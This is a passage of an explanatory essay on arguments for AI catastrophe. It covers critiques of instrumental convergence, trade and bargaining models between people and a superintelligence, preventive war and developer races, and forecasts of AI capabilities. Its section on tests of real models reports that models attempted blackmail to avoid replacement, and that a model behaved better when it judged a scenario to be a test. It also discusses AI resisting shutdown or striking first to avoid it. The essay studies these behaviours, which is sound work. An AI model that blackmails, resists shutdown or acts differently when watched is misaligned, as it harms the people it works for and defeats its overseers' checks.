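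Misalignment is the usual explanation for why AI systems might disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but even a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires systems that give little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. In Stuart Russell's example, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing are less likely to make such mistakes than systems with a simple goal written into their code.

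That is a reasonable point about understanding, but a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act. Many people can explain why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he observes that the known cases of learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened.

He also makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support the third claim. One is that the theorem concerns shutdown, so it may explain why a system that was trying to take over would resist being switched off, but not why it would try to take over.

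Another objection is that developers could easily remove the incentive that the theorem describes. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most reward assignments favour going there. If agents behaved like this, developers could make them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike, the number of states doesn't reliably predict its behaviour, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

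The last objection concerns the reassigned rewards. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on the two, he would rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her doesn't make him more dangerous either, although most reassignments would then favour a crime. Similarly, a system's training might reliably produce one set of values, in which case the number of worse sets that are mathematically possible would be irrelevant.

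These objections succeed against the theorem as a forecast, but they don't show that training is reliable. The comparison with Thorstad's upbringing assumes that developers can instil decency in a machine about as dependably as parents do in a child. His third claim also refers to a wide range of agents, when one sufficiently capable system could be enough for a catastrophe. Proponents want the general claim because it would show that safe goals are hard to find. Without it, they could still worry about the first system that went wrong, but they would need evidence about how developers train real systems.

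### When nearly absolute power is within reach

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he considers an agent that pursues its goals rationally, but whose goals we know nothing about. He defines power as the range of results the agent can bring about, including those it can only make more or less likely.

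If one option lets an agent do everything another option does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival only adds possibilities.

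Most real choices add some possibilities and remove others, so it can be unclear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can solve this problem. A small case of his proof has four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest with a chance of one in six. The table shows the most that each of two agents could expect from each option.

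| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, and the second mainly wants the one good outcome, so they choose differently. We can't predict which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

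This difficulty disappears if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The exceptions are agents that expect to do very well without power, or that would lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world like today's, where pursuing power is risky and even the strongest agents cannot hope to come close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what AI systems will do.

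On Tarsney's account, greater capability sharpens the conflict mainly by bringing nearly absolute power within reach. Superintelligence is only one way that could happen. Bales and colleagues point out that software is easy to copy, so very many merely competent systems might become powerful if they cooperated. People might also hand over control voluntarily, for example by letting AI command military drones.

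One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, where each would defer to any topping another suggested. All of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another. A system that reliably deferred to people could therefore be very powerful without threatening them. Tarsney leaves open whether developers will find it hard to build such systems, and he doesn't claim that the systems' goals will be anything like random.

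### Many values instead of one

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, thinks it is a mistake to picture an AI system as having a fixed goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces values to the need of living things to keep themselves alive. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is acting on a value that evolution gave it because bitter berries are often poisonous. Evolution also made animals compete for food and status, which is why people seek wealth and start wars. Language models have no such history. Companies and users select them for being useful, so Heylighen expects them to be submissive, and worries more that they will flatter disturbed people or help criminals.

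This account explains why an AI system might lack a lust for power, but Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown without one, because shutdown would prevent it from playing chess. Selection for usefulness may not rule out such behaviour either. An assistant that is good at acquiring money, data and computing time can do more for its users, and Thompson (2026) notes in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers might train systems to acquire resources for this reason.

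Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models, because they learn facts and values together from the same human texts. He thinks there is no chance that a model asked for a plan to make as many paperclips as possible would propose using human flesh. He also does not think that a system could be both highly intelligent and devoted to a single goal. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world is far more complicated. To cope with this complexity, an intelligent agent needs many values that direct its attention to what is relevant. These values also restrain one another, as when a hungry person wants to lose weight.

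Chess shows the weakness in the argument about complexity. No computer can examine every sequence of moves, yet chess programs that aim only to win beat every human. Similarly, an AI system's plan for acquiring resources would not have to be perfect to be dangerous, only better than the plans of the people trying to stop it.

Heylighen's point about plural values is more persuasive, and it supports Thorstad's example of the bank. A system that cared about many of the things people care about would have reasons to hold back even when power was useful. How much this protects people depends on whether those values still guide the system when they conflict with a task, particularly after companies have trained it to finish long tasks by itself.

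### What people could offer a superintelligence

The arguments so far concern what an AI system would want. Even if it wants more resources and cares nothing for people, it might do better by trading with them than by robbing them. Economists have a standard explanation of why even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. Imagine that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 kilograms of zinc or 1,000 chip designs, while a human worker can produce 5 kilograms of zinc or one design. To make a kilogram of zinc, the system gives up ten designs, while the worker gives up only a fifth of a design. If the system makes designs and trades one for each kilogram of the worker's zinc, both are better off.

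Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers how far self-interest would restrain a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. He begins with a system that governments can still punish. It trades instead of stealing as long as people would rather pay for enforcement than put up with theft.

He then considers the first of several cases in which no outside authority enforces the rules. Here the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes too much, people can move their work to a rival's territory, so a patient system takes less in order to keep them.

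Thompson next considers a case without rivals, where people have nowhere else to go. A patient system would then behave like a dictator who lives on taxes. In an example with invented numbers, the system could seize 100 tonnes of zinc this year, after which discouraged workers would produce only 20 tonnes a year for it to take. Or it could take 60 tonnes every year and leave people enough to make working worthwhile. Taxing gives up 40 tonnes now to gain 40 tonnes in every later year. In Thompson's model, this is the better choice if the system values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan, and warns that giving AI short-term goals to make it safer could backfire.

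In Thompson's bleakest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, the system has to pay them in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough, and otherwise it will ignore them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient system and people who can neither punish it nor escape.

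Thompson counts catastrophe as avoided if the system keeps people alive in order to tax them. He accepts that it might become "a rational slave-owner" that provides food and health care because healthy slaves produce more, but permanent slavery would itself be an existential catastrophe.

The models also assume that people are worth the resources they use. The standard case for trade compares trading with leaving the other party alone, but a sufficiently strong system could instead take the worker's land and energy. If those resources would support machines that produced 50 kilograms of zinc an hour, the system would lose by letting the worker have them. Thompson answers that human labour would be cheap because people have few better uses for their time. That may be true, but people still need farmland, water and warmth, and employing them even at a low wage would be a loss if machines could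 produce more with the same resources.

Thompson's reasoning is therefore most useful while AI systems still depend on people, which is also when Richards and colleagues expected a superintelligence to keep people alive. If a system needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, Thompson suggests that they might offer it something in return for stopping, but it is hard to see what they could offer. Even if both sides could gain from a bargain, they would have to trust each other to keep it.

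### What tests of real models have found

Researchers can now observe what models do when their goals conflict with those of the people in charge, at least in invented situations. In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study of 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between goals, the models almost never attempted blackmail.

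The scenario left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so these rates are not estimates of how often anything similar would happen in an office. But they are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's expectation that models trained on human writing will hardly ever produce unethical responses. The result is ambiguous evidence about goals, because human writing also contains many stories about blackmail, and a model may have been continuing a familiar plot rather than pursuing a goal it would also pursue elsewhere.

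Simpler systems can show more clearly what training produces. Bales and colleagues describe one that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It picked up shields for protection, but kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they served no purpose. Collecting shields is harmless, but a system that had learned to gather money or computing time in the same way might keep doing so after its task no longer required it. Thorstad's reservation applies here, since a system this simple may be a poor guide to more capable ones.

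Another weakness of tests on more advanced models is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before it acted. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so its belief may not explain all of the difference, but the gap is large enough to make an average over both kinds of run misleading.

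A low rate of violations in tests is less reassuring for an agent that does a lot of work without supervision. At a rate of 3 per cent, an agent with 1,000 comparable opportunities would commit about 30 violations. The number could be much higher if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. If it recognised nine tests out of ten and committed no violations in those, a measured rate of 3 per cent would mean a rate of 30 per cent when it believed the situation was real. The model might also behave just as well in real use as in tests, and the 3 per cent figure alone is not enough to tell which is true.

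## Whether expectation alone can set agents against each other

People can fight over an AI system before it exists. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive weapon in five years may see a reason to attack this year, while the rival is still weak. This can happen even if the weapon never arrives. Political scientists worked out this reasoning for ordinary wars long before anyone applied it to AI.

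### Why rivals usually have a deal available

War kills people and destroys property, so two rational governments would both do better to divide whatever they are disputing roughly as a war would, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. He also doubts some of the larger claims about AI and military power.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein models two sides that want the same resources, whose total value we can set at 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that the war has not destroyed. In his example, side A has a 50 per cent chance of victory and war destroys 20 per cent of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side. A prefers peace if its share is more than 0.4, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than 0.6, since B then keeps more than 0.4.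 Any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better for both sides than war. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the value that fighting would have destroyed.

In general, if A wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d*, the range runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), a misprint that would leave no range in his own example.

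If A's chance of victory were 80 per cent, the range of acceptable deals would run from 0.64 to 0.84. Greater strength gets A better terms, but a deal still exists. Opposed goals don't rule out a deal either, since each side in this model wants the whole pot. To explain a war, we need to know what stopped the two sides from finding a deal or keeping it.

One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If A and B each think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, each values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and no division of the pot can give both that much. If they are mildly overconfident, and each puts its chance at 60 per cent, each needs only 0.48, and a narrow range of deals is still acceptable to both. Fearon pointed out that rational leaders could correct such mistakes by sharing what they know. But each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and may have to hide its best weapons to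 keep them effective, so neither can believe what the other tells it.

### When nobody can enforce the deal

The other main obstacle is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to a fight but cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. This problem can lead to a preventive attack, which one side makes now because it expects the other to be stronger later. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) distinguishes this from a pre-emptive attack, which a government makes because it fears that the enemy is about to strike.

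A two-round example shows how the problem arises. Two states divide one pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the stronger state has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and the winner takes both pots, less the 10 per cent of each that the war destroys. If they keep the peace, a new technology will, with probability *q*, reduce the stronger state's chance of victory to 10 per cent by next year. Otherwise its chance stays at 90 per cent. A war next year would destroy 10 per cent of that year's pot.

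For the stronger state, fighting now is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62.

The most it can get this year by keeping the peace is the whole pot, or 1. Next year's share depends on what the rival could gain by fighting. If the balance of power has not changed, the rival could expect 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 from a war, so the stronger state can keep up to 0.91. If the balance has changed, the rival could expect 0.81, which leaves at most 0.19. Averaging these and adding this year's pot gives

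1 + 0.91(1 − *q*) + 0.19*q* = 1.91 − 0.72*q*.

The stronger state attacks if war, which is worth 1.62 to it, is worth more than the most it can get from peace. This happens when *q* exceeds 0.29/0.72, or about 0.40. If *q* is 0.3, peace is worth up to 1.69 and the state can accept a deal, but if *q* is 0.5, peace is worth at most 1.55 and it goes to war. Only the expectation differs between the two cases, since both sides have the same goals and the same strength today. A government that mistakenly believed *q* was 0.5 would therefore start a war to stop a change that was never going to happen.

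The war wastes resources even when the decline is certain. If *q* is 1, fighting now is worth 1.62 to the stronger state and 0.18 to its rival. If the rival could bind itself to hand over 0.86 of the pot in both years, the stronger state would get 1.72 and the rival 0.28, so both would do better than by fighting. But next year the rival could get 0.81 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.14. Both sides know this in advance, and no court or police force could enforce the promise, so the stronger state can't rely on it.

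Fearon stressed that the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. In the example, nobody expects a war next year, but the declining state would get only 0.19 in that year's peace.

The example assumes that both sides agree on *q*, care about next year as much as this year, and judge gambles by their average result. It also assumes the most generous peace available, in which the rival gives up the whole first pot and asks for no more than its war value in the second. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

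| Change to the example | The stronger state attacks if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| The rival takes all the gains from peace next year | 0.26 |
| The chance of victory would fall only to 50% | 0.81 |
| War destroys 20% of the pot | 0.75 |
| War destroys 30% of the pot | It never attacks |

The second row is closest to Fearon's own model, in which the rising state makes the demands once it is strong. The result depends heavily on the size of the expected shift and on how much war would destroy. If war would destroy more than about 26 per cent of the pot, the stronger state keeps the peace even if its decline is certain.

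Some historical cases resemble the example. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing a weapon it did not yet have. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon notes that Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but that nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

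### Applying the model to people and AI systems

Goldstein asks whether the same problems would arise between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human labour across much of the economy. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. He leaves out much weaker systems because they would pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with ants. Even without a government of their own, the systems he considers might fight as guerrillas in a civil war or act through a large corporation.

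Humanity would be the declining side. AI systems have improved steadily as developers have used more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and systems that improve other systems could speed up progress further. People could therefore expect any bargain they made today to get worse for them. The AI system could work this out too, and might attack first because it expected people to shut it down. Rendall and colleagues describe the same situation, in which each side has a reason to attack even though both would rather cooperate.

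Some likely disputes would make matters worse because they concern power itself. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who allowed it to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, since even limited self-improvement would shift some power. Baliga and Sjöström call a related problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to come back stronger. They add that a series of small deals may preserve the peace if power grows smoothly with resources and the other side can at least keep short-term promises. People could likewise give an AI system a little more freedom after each period of good conduct, though this would fail if one step produced a sudden jump in its abilities.

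Goldstein also expects the two sides to misjudge each other's strength. There is no obvious way to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. AI systems also act unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. But shared ignorance need not lead to disagreement, because both sides might agree that the outcome was highly uncertain. Goldstein accepts this, but adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, that each side would have reasons to bluff, and that many people would assume an AI system could never be more than an obedient servant. The last of these is a forecast about human psychology, and it would be the most dangerous if it came true, because people who are certain of winning see no reason to offer the other side anything.

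If a war did start, the two sides might find it hard to limit. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often stop at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, because each expects the other to stop there too. Goldstein illustrates the choice with these payoffs:

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
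|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint, but with these numbers restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies can build that confidence by sparing each other's cities and civilians. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to spare, and its data centres may stand inside human cities, so the two sides may have no equivalent restraint to exchange. Fearon doubted that two states would start a war because of a coordination problem of this kind, since they could talk to each other. Talking would help less if the two sides could not identify any limit that protected them both.

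Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause. Better tests of AI abilities, research on how models work and war games could reduce disagreement about who would win. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities would reduce the expected shift in power. To make up for the missing lines, he suggests separating civilian from military AI, publishing a list that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers, or giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also proposes trade, property rights and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions.

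Of these proposals, giving AI systems territory and property would make them more powerful, which repeats Ethelred's trap, whereas limiting their capabilities deals with the cause directly. In the two-round example, an expected fall to 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent doubles the probability needed to justify an attack. Goldstein's analysis also assumes conflicting goals and strategic ability. It explains why such a conflict might turn violent but does not estimate how likely the conflict is.

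### Expectations between states

Governments already meet most of Goldstein's conditions, since they have rival goals, plan strategically and answer to no higher authority. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) raises the possibility that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. During that period, governments would have to act on expectations alone.

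Rendall and colleagues argue that in a race between the United States and China, either country might lose, the race might provoke a war, or both might lose control of what they built. They attribute the danger of war partly to uncertainty. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capabilities, so the two governments could reach opposite conclusions about which was ahead. One might also enter a crisis unaware that the other had broken into its computers. Some analysts also fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a search directed by a superintelligence. But a government that merely feared losing its deterrent might be quicker to fire in a crisis.

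Lindsay (2024) shows in *The More Dismal Science* why the bargaining model gives no simple forecast about military AI. If everyone could see that AI had made one country stronger, its rivals might make concessions and avoid a war. But many AI weapons would depend on secrecy, so the country could not display its strength without helping its rivals counter it. Robots might reduce what both sides lose by fighting, which narrows the range of deals both would accept, or make war more destructive, which widens it. AI also gives states more to fight over. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

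*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. Its best-known proposal, "mutually assured AI malfunction", uses the threat of preventive attack as a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe it as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

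Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. It would be much harder to tell when ordinary AI research had become a bid for dominance, and a state that guessed wrong would be sabotaging a harmless project. Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop such a bid. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening each other at all, and recommends restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would have the United States prepare to withstand attacks that use AI, whoever wins the race and however fast it goes. A state that can withstand a rival's new capabilities has less to fear from waiting.

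Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more general argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The usual reason to race is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, and rivals understand it, they have a strong reason to stop the leader by force before it succeeds. The belief that makes the race seem necessary therefore also makes it dangerous. This is a good reply to people who expect total dominance, but it is weaker against someone who expects only a moderate advantage, which could be worth competing for but not worth a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack while the lead was growing.

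Mistakenly expecting a race could also start one. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed this story. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, differs slightly, reporting that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but matters less to Chinese developers than it does in Silicon Valley.

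CNAS also wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a *South China Morning Post* report that appears in Quick Luddite Notes' *Look who wants to start another war!*. A think tank's advice is far from a government's decision, but these are proposals to prepare for attacks on a technology that nobody has yet built.

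### Races between developers

The expectation of a decisive prize could lead companies to take risks with everyone's safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. A less careful team works faster, but if it wins, its system is more likely to cause a disaster.

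A case with two laboratories shows the mechanism. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system will be safe. Its speed is its skill minus its care, and the faster laboratory wins. The leader's skill exceeds the follower's by 0.2, and both know it. Each values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, and the follower values the leader's safe success at 0.5.

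If the leader chooses a care level of 0.4, the follower can win only by going below 0.2. Winning would be worth less than 0.2 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader therefore can't go above 0.4 without losing the race, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

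| Value the follower puts on the leader's safe success | Highest level of care the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

The rows differ only in how much the follower minds losing; the laboratories have the same skills and technology in each. If the follower regards the leader's success as no better than a disaster, it will risk almost anything to prevent that success, and the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

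Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take greater risks when they know more about one another's abilities. This complicates Goldstein's advice to measure AI capabilities more accurately. Good measurements could stop two governments from both expecting to win a war, but they could also lead two laboratories to conclude that the race is close enough to justify taking less care over safety.

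The model assumes that whoever finishes first wins everything. Companies that can profit well from second place have less reason to take risks. Their choice depends on what they believe about the prize. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats the decision to accelerate as depending on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

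Competition is dangerous even among developers who all mean well, because they may disagree about what is safe. Suppose five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", since the least cautious developer decides for everyone.

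### Reasons a government might not strike

A leader who thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no motive to attack anyone over it. In the two-round example, that leader puts *q* close to zero. Rendall and colleagues think this disbelief makes preventive war less likely, though it also leaves governments less prepared for a loss of control.

The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from research by RAND, an American policy institute, on preventive attack. Explaining powerful AI to policymakers might help them prepare for it, but might also give them a reason to fight over it. Staying silent would hardly solve this, because leaders will form some view of AI anyway, and a leader who suddenly learned of a rival's progress would have less time to look for a peaceful response. Disbelief in powerful AI is also less likely to prevent conflict now that American lawmakers have proposed laws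 about superintelligence.

The destruction a war would cause is a stronger restraint. In the example, the stronger state stops attacking once war would destroy 26 per cent of the pot. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than that. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A cyberattack would destroy much less than a war, so nuclear weapons deter sabotage less, though sabotage could still escalate.

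RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It judges a state relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. This fits the two-round example, in which the attacker is strong today and expects to lose its advantage. A state without AGI might have more to fear from the future but less chance of winning a war now.

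New technology may also change the balance of power more slowly than people expect. CNAS points out that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. A slower or smaller shift gives rivals more time to adjust and less reason to attack.

Fear can also lead governments to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends models of a race to include dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation. Rendall and colleagues note that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share its best safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But a government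 convinced that a rival's project would kill everyone would have an even stronger motive to destroy it.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussion. CNAS thinks the prospects for diplomacy on AI have improved since then, and wants the agenda to include the possible arrival of AGI.

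Any promise of restraint from such talks would face the problem in the two-round example if neither country could check whether the other was keeping it, or penalize the other for breaking it. A communication channel requires less trust. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, officials could use the channel to explain the accident before anyone mistook it for an attack. Both governments would want them to do so, whichever expected to be stronger in a few years.

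## How speculative the prospect still is

In the example of the two rival states, the decision to attack depended on how likely a new technology was to upset the balance between them soon. Setting priorities for AI requires judging both how likely it is that AI far more autonomous than today's agents will arrive within a few years and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does. Evidence about its arrival has accumulated quickly since 2025, and people often treat that evidence as evidence about catastrophe too.

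### How long a task AI can finish

METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. According to Faisal, the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a horizon of one week's work now would become ten weeks' work by late 2027.

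Even specialists expected slower progress. In January, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though it had so few long tasks that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, so its November result of a working week isn't strictly comparable with her forecast, but it is near the top of the range she thought likely.

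The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

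Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in length. Above 30 minutes, where recent progress has been, the relationship between length and difficulty is more regular.

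A more serious doubt concerns the kind of task. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and warned that it might not be general. Newsroom America reports that models still fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

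### How much AI research AI is doing

Recursive self-improvement depends on how much AI can contribute to AI research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much it already contributes there. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their main conclusion is that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or threefold. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

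Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. What the remaining evidence shows depends partly on whose models are counted. METR found that progress had become 1.9 times as fast when it used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, but 1.4 times as fast when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

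The AI Futures Project relied heavily on this assessment when it revised its forecasts five days later. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses several methods to forecast when a company would prefer a research staff made up only of AIs to the best human researchers working without AI.

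| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly every task before 2028.

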